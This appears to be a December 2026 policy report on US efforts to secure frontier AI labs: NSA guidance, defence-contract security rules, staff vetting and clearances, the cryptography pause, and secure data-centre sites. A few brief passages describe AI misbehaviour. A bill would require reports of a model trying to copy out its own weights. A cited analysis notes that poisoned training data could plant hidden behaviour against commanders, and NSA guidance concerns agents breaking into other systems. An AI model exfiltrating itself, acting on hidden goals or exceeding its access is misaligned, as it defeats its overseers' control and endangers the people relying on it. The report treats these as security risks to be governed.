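| Contact with labs | NSA must consult leading developers and visit AI facilities | The same | Optional |
| Classified briefings | None required | NSA must prepare materials to brief service providers | None required |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
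| Public version | Required | Required | Optional |

The most ambitious item Congress left out was the study of the government's role. The House bill would have required the NSA to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, including staff vetting, clearances and emergency plans. Aschenbrenner had predicted such a project, and Gladstone AI had examined what one would need. But the bill ordered only an analysis and stated that this part of the playbook did not authorise regulation or enforcement.

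Neither bill would have placed a duty on the labs. The law is weaker than the bills because Congress asked less of the NSA. Under the House bill's timetable, the NSA would have owed Congress a final report by 14 September 2026, and the public would have received a version of it. The law sets no timetable, so a committee asking why the guidance is late cannot point to a missed deadline.

The bills also contain some evidence of RAND's influence. Both required the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to secure AI models against states and other well-resourced attackers. RAND runs several such centres, and its 2024 study matches the description closely. Whoever drafted the House bill very likely knew that work. The law is weaker evidence of RAND's influence, because section 6601 mentions only "research entities".

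### Whether the NSA had published the guidance

No clear sign of the guidance had appeared by early December 2026. The NSA's public list of advisories has fifteen entries dated from 22 July to 23 November 2026, and none has a title that fits section 6601. The closest is the September advisory on distillation. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, published an overview in June 2026. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* covers the NSA's work on AI security at some length but does not describe any finished guidance on theft. The NSA could have released a document earlier in the year that drew little notice, or a classified one that would not appear on a public list.

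The agency did publish other advice on AI in 2026. In April it joined Australian and other agencies in publishing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance for organisations that adopt AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision (NSA, 2026). In October it published ten practices for handling incidents in which an agent under test does something its user did not intend, such as breaking into another system. The NSA's announcement (2026) lists NIST and CISA as co-authors. An agent that moves data out of a lab is also a security problem, but defences against it may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

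By October the federal government had renamed the NSA's AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, explains that the government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some experts thought the new term more aspirational than accurate.

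Labs had some official advice on securing model weights before section 6601. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA's centre published with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies in April 2024, recommends isolating the storage of weights and hardening the interfaces used to access them. But it is mainly for organisations that run models built by someone else, and it is much shorter than the study of labs and their supply chains that Congress later ordered. A later guide by the NSA and its allies covers AI supply chain risks. Its advice includes mapping vulnerabilities and keeping an incident response plan, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. This overlaps with section 6601, but Congress also wanted to know which parts of the supply chain would help a rival state catch up if stolen.

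Executive Order 14409 left out the industry partnerships that Rosen and Covino wanted, but the White House called for them the same month in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the NSA's centre and three cabinet-level officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint break-in exercises, security research and the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. This help could be more useful to a lab than a manual, since NSA specialists could look at its actual systems. The memorandum leaves the choice of partners and services open, so its effect depends on how many labs take part and what the agencies offer them.

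The same memorandum orders a joint strategy, also within 120 days, that sets baseline AI security practices for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. The memorandum does not address these practices to labs, but a lab could adopt them, as companies often do with government standards.

### Technical standards for protecting weights

NIST, which writes many of the technical standards that American companies use, addressed the security of model weights before the labs' security became a political issue. In July 2024 it published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which adapts its general advice on secure software to AI and recommends protecting model weights from unauthorised access and modification. In the same month the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, released a draft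 of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which treated model theft as one of the risks that developers should manage.

Neither document provides a way to measure which attackers a lab could keep out, as RAND's scale does. A lab could follow the practices in the first document and still not know whether it could keep out a criminal gang, let alone a state. Both documents are voluntary, though a contract or regulation could make such practices compulsory.

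NIST's more recent work has been on responding to incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) announced a report on a May 2026 meeting where more than 400 people discussed cyberattacks on AI systems, as well as misuse and malfunction. NIST may update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and develop new resources for companies that build models. These would help a lab investigate a theft and limit the damage.

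CAISI seems an obvious choice to write a fuller standard because it already has voluntary agreements with frontier developers, but its main job is to evaluate what models can do. Horizon found that the executive order gave NIST only a consulting role and that the memorandum did not mention the Commerce Department. OpenAI and others in industry were pressing the government to keep CAISI's role in evaluations, which left the centre's future uncertain in mid-2026.

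### Security as a condition of defence contracts

Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The department must then amend its procurement regulations, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the standards. The requirement applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI, so it could bind a cloud provider as well as the lab that trained the model.

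The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) broadly defines what contractors must protect, including a system's source code, its model weights, the methods and data used to develop it, and the software used to judge its trustworthiness. Weights that stay on a lab's own servers appear to count if the Defense Department has acquired the system they belong to. A new, unreleased model could be the most attractive target for a foreign spy, but it appears to fall outside the definition until the lab sells it to the department, except where it shares code or methods with a model the department uses.

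The framework must cover theft, tampering, insider threats, supply chain weaknesses, monitoring and incident reporting. Security must be proportionate to the harm that would result if someone stole or altered the system. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains that someone who poisons a model's training data could give it hidden behaviour that works against military commanders, so poor security at a supplier can endanger the armed forces.

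The department must build as far as possible on rules that contractors already know, including NIST's 800 series of security publications and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Under the certification scheme, which has several levels, defence contractors show that they protect sensitive but unclassified government information on their computers. Extending the scheme to AI under section 1513 would broaden its purpose to include protecting the contractor's own product.

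The strictest requirements are for the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest the most capable attackers. These requirements must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government systems that handle classified information and support military and intelligence operations. RAND's levels do not appear in the law, but the government expects foreign intelligence services to attack national security systems, so a lab at SL3 would probably fall short. Congress also told the department to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, which gives officials a legal reason to require less protection.

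It is unclear how far the department had got by December 2026. The law sets no deadline for the framework or the procurement rule. It required the department to update the congressional defence committees on its progress by 16 June 2026, but the committees need not publish it. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described section 1513 as an order to develop requirements and did not report a finished framework.

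The department's AI strategy treats delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, and a special board looks for obstacles to remove. Kraus therefore suspected that officials might be less cautious than Congress intended in carrying out the law's separate provision on assessing AI models. But Kraus thought Congress and the department agreed on cybersecurity, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had included secure use in the department's definition of responsible AI.

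*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) required the department to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, covering threats such as tampering and "model extraction", in which someone reconstructs a model from its answers. It also required a review of existing practices, with a report to Congress by 31 August 2026. Labs might have to adjust their products to meet the policy, but the section does not require them to secure their own premises.

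### Why only willing contractors are bound

Contract conditions bind only the companies that agree to them. If a lab signs and then fails to meet the terms, the department can end the contract. A lab can avoid the terms by never selling to the department, or by giving up the business if it finds them too expensive. Section 1513 gives officials no power to inspect or fine a company simply because it has trained a powerful model. Congress would have to impose a general duty on developers before officials could do that.

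The arrangement can still affect important companies. In December 2025 Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers military staff models from companies such as Google and xAI. Security work done for the military may also protect other customers, since a lab is unlikely to secure one copy of a model's weights and leave an identical copy poorly guarded.

But the department also needs the labs. The June memorandum told defence and intelligence agencies to buy AI faster so that they could get the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also ordered them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, which include keeping AI systems confidential and preventing suppliers from disabling AI that the military depends on. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. A department under pressure to buy quickly may hesitate to reject one of the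 few companies with a leading model, even if that company's security is poor.

Mitch and colleagues' RAND report proposed extending FedRAMP, the federal cloud-approval programme, to AI developers that supply the government. This would apply the same idea to sales across the whole federal government, whereas section 1513 covers one department, though a very large buyer. The report also tied its proposed tiers to security levels. Section 1513 follows a similar principle by making requirements proportionate, but the department still has to decide where each tier begins and what it requires.

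A lab that refused the conditions would lose more revenue under the RAND version, because it would lose civilian as well as military agencies as customers. That would probably persuade a company with large federal sales to accept the conditions, but a well-funded lab that sells mainly to consumers might do without the government's money.

### A bill on reporting theft

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June 2026. The bill would add a reporting clause to the Defense Department's contracts with companies that supply frontier models. Contractors would have to make an initial report within 72 hours of discovering a theft of model weights, credible evidence of an attempted theft, or an attempt by a model to copy out its own weights.

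The clause would apply to any model that the contractor develops, so a contractor that found an intruder in the system storing an unreleased model would have to report the break-in even if the department had not bought that model. The contractor would report how the intruder got in, what it had done in response, and whether weights or source code had been taken. The department would pass the report to the NSA's AI Security Center, among others, and notify the armed services committees within a week. In this respect the bill goes further than section 1513.

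However, it would not require labs to improve their security, and a lab with weak security would comply as long as it reported each theft on time. Prompt reports could still help the NSA notice that the same attackers were targeting several companies, and they would give Congress evidence it now lacks about how often such attacks succeed.

The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee the day it was introduced. The bill would also restrict autonomous weapons and the military's use of AI to track people in the United States, and both restrictions are more contentious than the incident reporting clause. Congress could enact the reporting clause without the rest by adding it to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Industry groups were still asking for additions to the NDAA in November 2026, but a reporting clause would bind contractors only if it remained in the bill after the final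 negotiations.

### Scores for December 2026

Official guidance is rated "guidance" because of the documents already published, whether or not the NSA has finished the one that Congress ordered. Section 1513 is rated "government programme" under the scale's rule for contract conditions, although the department may not yet have put those conditions into any contract.

| Recommendation | Score | Fit |
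|---|---|---|
| Official security guidance for labs | Guidance | Existing advice covers weights only in part; section 6601 orders fuller guidance on theft by states, with no deadline and no clear sign of publication |
| Security conditions in government contracts | Government programme | Ordered for Defense Department suppliers only; covers the AI that the department acquires; progress on the framework unclear |
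| Reports of weight theft by defence contractors | Proposed only | S. 4656, introduced in June 2026, would require reports but no particular level of security |

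## Vetting and security clearances for lab staff in the United States

An employee who works with model weights may be able to steal them without hacking anything. A foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit or pressure such a person than to get past a lab's technical defences. Several of the proposals therefore called for staff vetting, which can refer to three quite different procedures.

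### Background checks, government screening and clearances

In a private background check, the lab or a firm it hires confirms an applicant's identity, education and past jobs, speaks to references, and looks for a criminal record where the law allows. Neither can search intelligence files, so an applicant whom the FBI already suspects of working for another government could easily pass.

In government screening, a public agency checks a private-sector worker's details against its own databases. Passing does not entitle the worker to see classified information. Mitch and colleagues took two American programmes as models. Transport workers who need access to ports must pass identity, criminal-history and terrorism checks before they receive a credential. Chemical plants had to screen staff against the government's terrorist watchlist until the programme's legal authority lapsed in 2023. That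 screening identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

A security clearance is a formal decision that someone may see classified material. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about past addresses, jobs, finances and foreign contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates, and officials weigh risks such as foreign influence and debt. Checks of criminal, financial and terrorism databases continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. Applicants must be US citizens and must be sponsored by a government agency or a contractor with classified work.

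Labs and think tanks have wanted clearances for different reasons. Anthropic asked for faster clearances in 2025 so that labs and intelligence agencies could exchange secret information. RAND's researchers also wanted to use clearance investigations to protect the labs' own secrets, which are mostly unclassified. A lab could have some employees cleared to read threat reports and still let people whom no agency has investigated access its weights.

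### Which staff the proposals would cover

Mitch and colleagues suggested three ways for the government to help vet people who hold or seek sensitive roles. The DCSA could investigate researchers and grant them clearances even if they did no government work. It could also run selected parts of an investigation, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence, and let the lab decide what to do with the findings. This second option would allow checks on foreign nationals, but the agency would first need new legal powers. In the simplest option, labs would submit names for a pass-or-fail screening like the one for port workers. The Department of Homeland Security, the Justice Department or a new body could run it.

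Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* went much further, calling for extreme vetting and clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom for staff to leave. He worried about algorithmic ideas as much as weights, so he had reason to include almost anyone who does research. The vetting proposed in Gladstone AI's 2025 report would apply to people who joined a government-backed superintelligence project.

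RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) has since given some support to Aschenbrenner's concern about ideas. It identifies 44 ways to obtain a lab's methods and design know-how. A spy could pick up some of this knowledge from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Protecting it against highly capable states could require intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work. The paper mainly recommends dividing the knowledge up so that fewer people know a whole method, which would also reduce the number of employees who need the strictest checks.

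*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's Institute for Progress proposal, includes personnel security in a national programme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what that security might involve. The draft, published in March 2026, comes from a nonprofit task force, and its contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA.

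The draft assigns every job at a lab to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. All staff would complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's form, and the lab would check it against sources that a private company may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the lab would also interview the employee and their references.

Obligations would increase with access. Employees at the third level would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth would have to tell the lab about their travel. Weight custodians, at the fifth level, would accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only they could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

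A lab could adopt all of this without asking any government. However, Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough for SL5, and list this among their main open questions. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. Their doubt deserves some weight because people who run security at the labs helped develop the scheme.

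### What the government offered

No federal screening programme appears to have been open to labs by December 2026. The closest provision was in NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered security partnerships with willing companies. Under the memorandum, the partnerships, due by 3 October, "may include" "assisting with personnel vetting", so officials could comply without vetting anyone. No public report had shown by early December that such help had begun, though agencies might not announce it.

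Lab employees can get clearances through the ordinary process if their employer does classified work for the government. There is no sign of the faster route Anthropic requested. Congress left staff vetting out of the security guidance it ordered the NSA to write.

The government used export law to act more forcefully on foreign staff. Under the export regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts that on 12 June 2026, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls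 on 30 June.

The Information, as cited by Just Security, reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the idea out of Executive Order 14409. Such a ban would need no vetting, since it would treat every foreign employee as a risk.

### What the labs did themselves

The labs have expanded their own counterintelligence teams. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, Ma (2026) reported that Anthropic had hired 33 people for such work in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Some companies pay former intelligence officers $500,000.

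According to Constantin's summary of a November 2026 *Financial Times* investigation, Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. OpenAI also keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

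In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs at the company and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined, when a hiring check would no longer help.

Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people, but they lose access to government databases when they leave government. A lab that employs dozens of them may therefore run better interviews and investigations but still miss information that an agency already has. No American rule requires labs to take any of these steps, whereas the European Union's code of practice for AI developers includes measures against insider threats.

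On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that labs need tighter controls on what employees can access. That seems a safer conclusion than a call for more vetting, because the bugging allegation remains unproven and, even if it is true, a background check might have found nothing wrong. Mitch and colleagues caution that government vetting focuses on espionage and terrorism and may miss people who are careless or want money.

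### The cryptography episode of December 2026

The idea of compulsory clearances for some lab staff surfaced in December 2026, in a dispute over research into breaking encryption. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

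The Trump administration asked three companies, including Anthropic and Google, to pause their AI-powered cryptography work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, according to the Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied.

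*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes how most of this became public within a week. The Information reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November. The NSA and technology companies issued a joint public warning on 2 December, causing a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. The NSA also told operators of national security systems to switch immediately to encryption that can resist quantum computers, according to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026).

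The next day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency also wanted a small team to do any further research in coordination with it.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement confirming that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings and were limiting customers' ability to use their models to look for such weaknesses, but they did not announce a pause.

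On 6 December, Reuters cited sources who said that the NSA had shared draft rules with AI companies that could require people in the industry to hold a government clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA was also considering a right to see significant findings first, and limits on how far commercial users could probe cryptographic algorithms with AI.

None of these rules was publicly in force. The labs had reportedly paused at the agency's request, and they had announced their other restrictions themselves. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions.

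The legal basis was equally unclear. Agencies often require clearances from private employees who do sensitive government work, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical research. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography. Reuters judged that a clearance rule would be the strictest American limit on the technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

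However, formal status may matter less than it seems. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, labs may already treat the NSA's requests almost as orders.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that codebreaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. He also called encryption something of a special case, so his remarks do not amount to support for company-wide clearances.

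The NSA's reported plan would cover a different group of people from the think tanks' proposals, because it would base clearances on what people study, not on what they could steal. A cryptographer at OpenAI would need a clearance, but a colleague with access to the weights of the company's best model would not. The plan also need not have come from a think tank, since the NSA ordinarily requires clearances for codebreaking work.

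### Objections and replies

Requiring security clearances for all research staff would probably exclude a large part of a lab's workforce, because many of the people who build frontier models come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who could not hold a clearance is smaller, since the estimate includes naturalised citizens and Americans who were educated abroad.

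Just Security recommends varying the checks by role and giving more weight to a person's conduct than to nationality. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government lists. Those who query unreleased models or test whether the models can help with weapons would face a closer review, and the few who could move raw weights would face the closest. American arms-export rules already allow some companies to screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties, and do not rule people out by nationality alone.

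This works less well for Chinese nationals. About 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, according to a survey by the think tank MacroPolo, cited by Just Security. Chinese nationals have no export licence exception comparable to those for partner countries, and the government's policy is to refuse them licences for arms-related technical data. Some would have to be kept off certain work even if they passed a check. American agencies may also know little about an applicant's life in China, which would make a clean result less reassuring.

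Employment law limits how far a lab can vet staff on its own. California bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application, though they can ask later. Another California law requires employers that hire an outside investigator to tell the candidate what the investigation covers and let them request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this requirement can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

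Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined roles. Either solution would make mistakes harder to correct, because a candidate who never learns the reason for a rejection can hardly dispute it. Mitch and colleagues note that databases contain old and incomplete entries that can flag innocent people.

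The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers from rejecting refugees and many permanent residents because they are not citizens, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A lab that reserved its cryptography jobs for citizens at the NSA's informal request would therefore have a weaker legal defense than one that followed a formal rule.

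Clearances are also slow. The DCSA had a substantial backlog when Mitch and colleagues wrote, and they feared that adding lab staff would lengthen it. The agency has since turned to AI. One of its officials said the technology makes many "little tiny decisions" and then passes the matter to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). If the official's account is accurate, slowness will become a weaker objection, though faster processing would not help employees who are not citizens.

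Finally, researchers may leave or never come. China recruits AI specialists, and Just Security argues that treating every foreigner as a suspect would help China. One of Reuters' two sources said the cryptography pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Reuters' other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expected the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

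Soghoian's argument is strong for mathematics, which anyone with a capable model can rediscover, but weaker for model weights, which a rival must steal or spend heavily to match. Strictly vetting the few people who can copy the weights would also drive away far fewer researchers than requiring clearances across a whole field.

### Scores for December 2026

NSPM-11 orders partnerships but leaves vetting optional, so government checks on lab staff count only as proposed. The score for clearances depends on two anonymous sources cited by Reuters. The cryptography pause would count as a voluntary arrangement, but it is not in the table because it stops a line of research and does not involve background checks.

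| Recommendation | Score | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Government screening or background checks for lab staff | Proposed only | Optional under NSPM-11, with no public sign that it has begun |
| Clearances for lab staff outside government contracts | Proposed only | Reportedly under consideration for cryptography work, and not for staff who handle weights |
| Faster clearances for lab staff | None found | The DCSA is speeding up checks in general, with no known special route for labs |

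## Secure sites for AI computing in the United States

Vetting reduces the risk that an employee will steal model weights, but an intruder who can reach the machines that store them may not need an employee's help. Several proposals therefore called for the government to help build data centres that a foreign state could not easily enter, tap or sabotage. The federal government has since offered land for some of the largest AI data centres ever planned, but it dropped the security conditions it had first attached to the offer.

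### What builders must decide early

The attack routes listed in RAND's 2024 study, which Nevo reprints in the Institute for Progress's proposal, include physical ones such as planting portable devices, evading door controls, tapping cables, armed break-ins and military takeover. An owner can add guards, locks and cameras to a data centre at any time, but its protection against armed seizure depends mainly on which country it is in.

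Other weaknesses are harder to fix after construction. Computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with the work they do, so someone nearby who measures either may be able to learn something about what they are processing. The defences, known in government as TEMPEST countermeasures, include shielding the whole room against radio waves and conditioning its power supply. In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include these measures in the original construction as far as practicable.

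The network also needs early planning. Because weights run to terabytes, a lab can protect them by physically limiting how fast data can leave the place where they are stored. At one megabit a second, for example, a terabyte would take about three months to transfer. The limit would still apply to an intruder who controlled every computer inside. It would also apply to the lab's own engineers, who would have to move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives. Training one model across several distant data centres requires them to exchange data constantly, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may be infeasible under such a limit.

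Hardware takes the longest to change because new security features take years to develop, so a lab has to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. Ideally, an AI chip would keep weights encrypted until they were inside it and block access even from the computer that controls it. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on that computer's processor for some of this protection, and that makers of commercial chips did not try to defend against physical attacks.

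The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommend that developers bring in security specialists before acquiring land or signing a lease. The association has a commercial interest in its members being hired early, but the advice is consistent with the examples above.

### From domestic clusters to an SL5 building

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the largest training clusters should be in the United States. He feared that a Middle Eastern government hosting one could seize it, or that China could obtain the weights there. He thought American natural gas could supply the power if the US government removed obstacles to construction. He also wanted the clusters cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. In January 2025 the US government tried to set security conditions for data centres abroad through an export rule.

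The Institute for Progress proposed "special compute zones", where the federal government would speed up permits and power for data centres of several gigawatts and expect strong security in return. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, suggested a similar exchange in a talk published in May 2025, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). She said the government could make cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, depend on a lab's security level. This could work because labs badly want power and permits, but the government loses its bargaining position if it grants them without conditions.

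Thiergart also thought that SL5, unlike the lower levels, would require industry and government to work together. Nevo goes further and wants the government to own the buildings. The sprint has three steps for facilities. First, CAISI and the Defense and Energy departments would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, what it would need, and whether an existing building could be converted. Next, one of the two departments would set up small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Engineers could test the defences there, and in an emergency the sites could house a model whose importance became clear only after training. Finally, the government and industry would build full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars and run them much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

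The SL5 draft of March 2026 leaves ownership to the labs and focuses on the design of the sites. It borrows from ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. Every system with network access to protected information would be in a "Red Zone", an enclosed space with soundproofed walls, no windows except where safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. People would enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, to stop anyone slipping in behind an authorised person. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how the lab stored its secrets.

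"Weight Enclaves" inside this protected network would hold the weights. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only software that the lab had tested and signed. Researchers could not write and run code there interactively, which would slow their work, but they could experiment more freely elsewhere on the network.

The network would have no outside connection, so the lab could not use it to serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to automating its own research, which may gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. The lab's offices in San Francisco could join the network through encrypted links if the offices met the same building rules. Engineers could then work from the city, which matters because, as Thiergart said in the talk, few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

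The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft therefore covers the items with the longest lead times, such as construction and hardware. The draft has an important weakness as a substitute for government involvement, because the lab's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit the Red Zones, so a company under pressure to open a data centre on time would be judging its own work. By contrast, a government official accredits the rooms where intelligence agencies keep their secrets.

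### Two orders on federal land

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14141* (2025) on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. Under the order, the Defense and Energy departments would lease land for frontier AI data centres to companies that accepted conditions on security, clean power and labour. This arrangement is much like the one that the Institute for Progress and Thiergart described. President Trump replaced the order on 23 July 2025 with *Executive Order 14318* (2025), which concentrates on faster permits. The table compares the two orders' provisions on land and security.

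| Subject | Order 14141, January 2025 | Order 14318, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Defense and Energy each to identify at least three sites, if possible | Interior and Energy to authorise use of sites they identify; Defense to lease land on bases where it sees a need |
| Applications | Companies to submit a security plan, including rules on access for staff and materials | No security plan |
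| Choice of developer | Security measures, and the ability to carry them out, among the criteria | No security criterion |
| Protection of the site and the weights | Leases to require adherence to cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards | Nothing for Energy sites; leases on bases "subject to security and force protection considerations" |
| New security guidelines | US AI Safety Institute to write them for frontier training and operation | None |
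| Tests of models | Companies to sign a research and evaluation agreement with the institute | None |
| Investors | Companies to report them, and to limit the role of any whom officials reject on security grounds | None |
| Computing hardware | Regulations with penalties, due within a year | None |

The later order kept none of the earlier order's security conditions for AI developers. The closest it comes is the phrase "force protection" in its provision on leases on military bases, which normally means keeping troops and installations safe. A base commander could use it to reject a data centre that endangered the base, but it would not clearly allow the commander to demand better protection for the tenant's model weights.

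The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by criticising the old order's climate and diversity requirements, but did not object to its security conditions. Those conditions may have lapsed only because they were in the same document, although the administration could have copied them into the new order.

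Revoking the order had a limited effect. Its conditions applied only on federal land, so a lab could avoid them by building elsewhere. Many also applied only to the extent that the two departments thought they served national security or the public interest. The order did not name a security level, and it required officials to choose from "available standards and guidelines" when none existed specifically for AI data centres. No company came under the lease terms, since the Energy Department did not invite bids until after the revocation. Still, the order would have given the department legal text to use in negotiations and required it to consider security when choosing a developer.

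### The Energy Department's sites in late 2026

The federal government kept offering land for AI data centers after President Biden's Order 14141, which began the offer, was no longer in force. In April 2025, while the order still applied, the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites and asked companies for their views. It hoped to start construction by the end of that year and operations by the end of 2027, according to BIC Magazine's *Department of Energy announces plan for AI data center*. These dates closely match the targets in the order. The article also reports that OpenAI wrote to the department in May to express interest. The department then chose four sites, all with a history of nuclear work: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

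The project that matters most for frontier AI is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio, which is not one of these sites. In August 2026 OpenAI joined the venture there, alongside the Japanese-owned developer SB Energy, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Energy Department. Construction is planned to take six years (Shillcock 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*). OpenAI intends to lease most of the campus (Forster 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*), and the lease is to run for 20 years (Law360, *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*). In October an assistant energy secretary, Tim Walsh, was still promoting the project as potentially the world's largest data centre (Steffen 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

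Paducah is at a similar stage. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) named the investment company Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra Energy to build the power supply. Private investors are to provide more than $100 billion, and the department expects construction to finish in 2031. The announcement covers jobs, electricity prices and water, but mentions no security conditions for the data centre and names no AI lab as a tenant.

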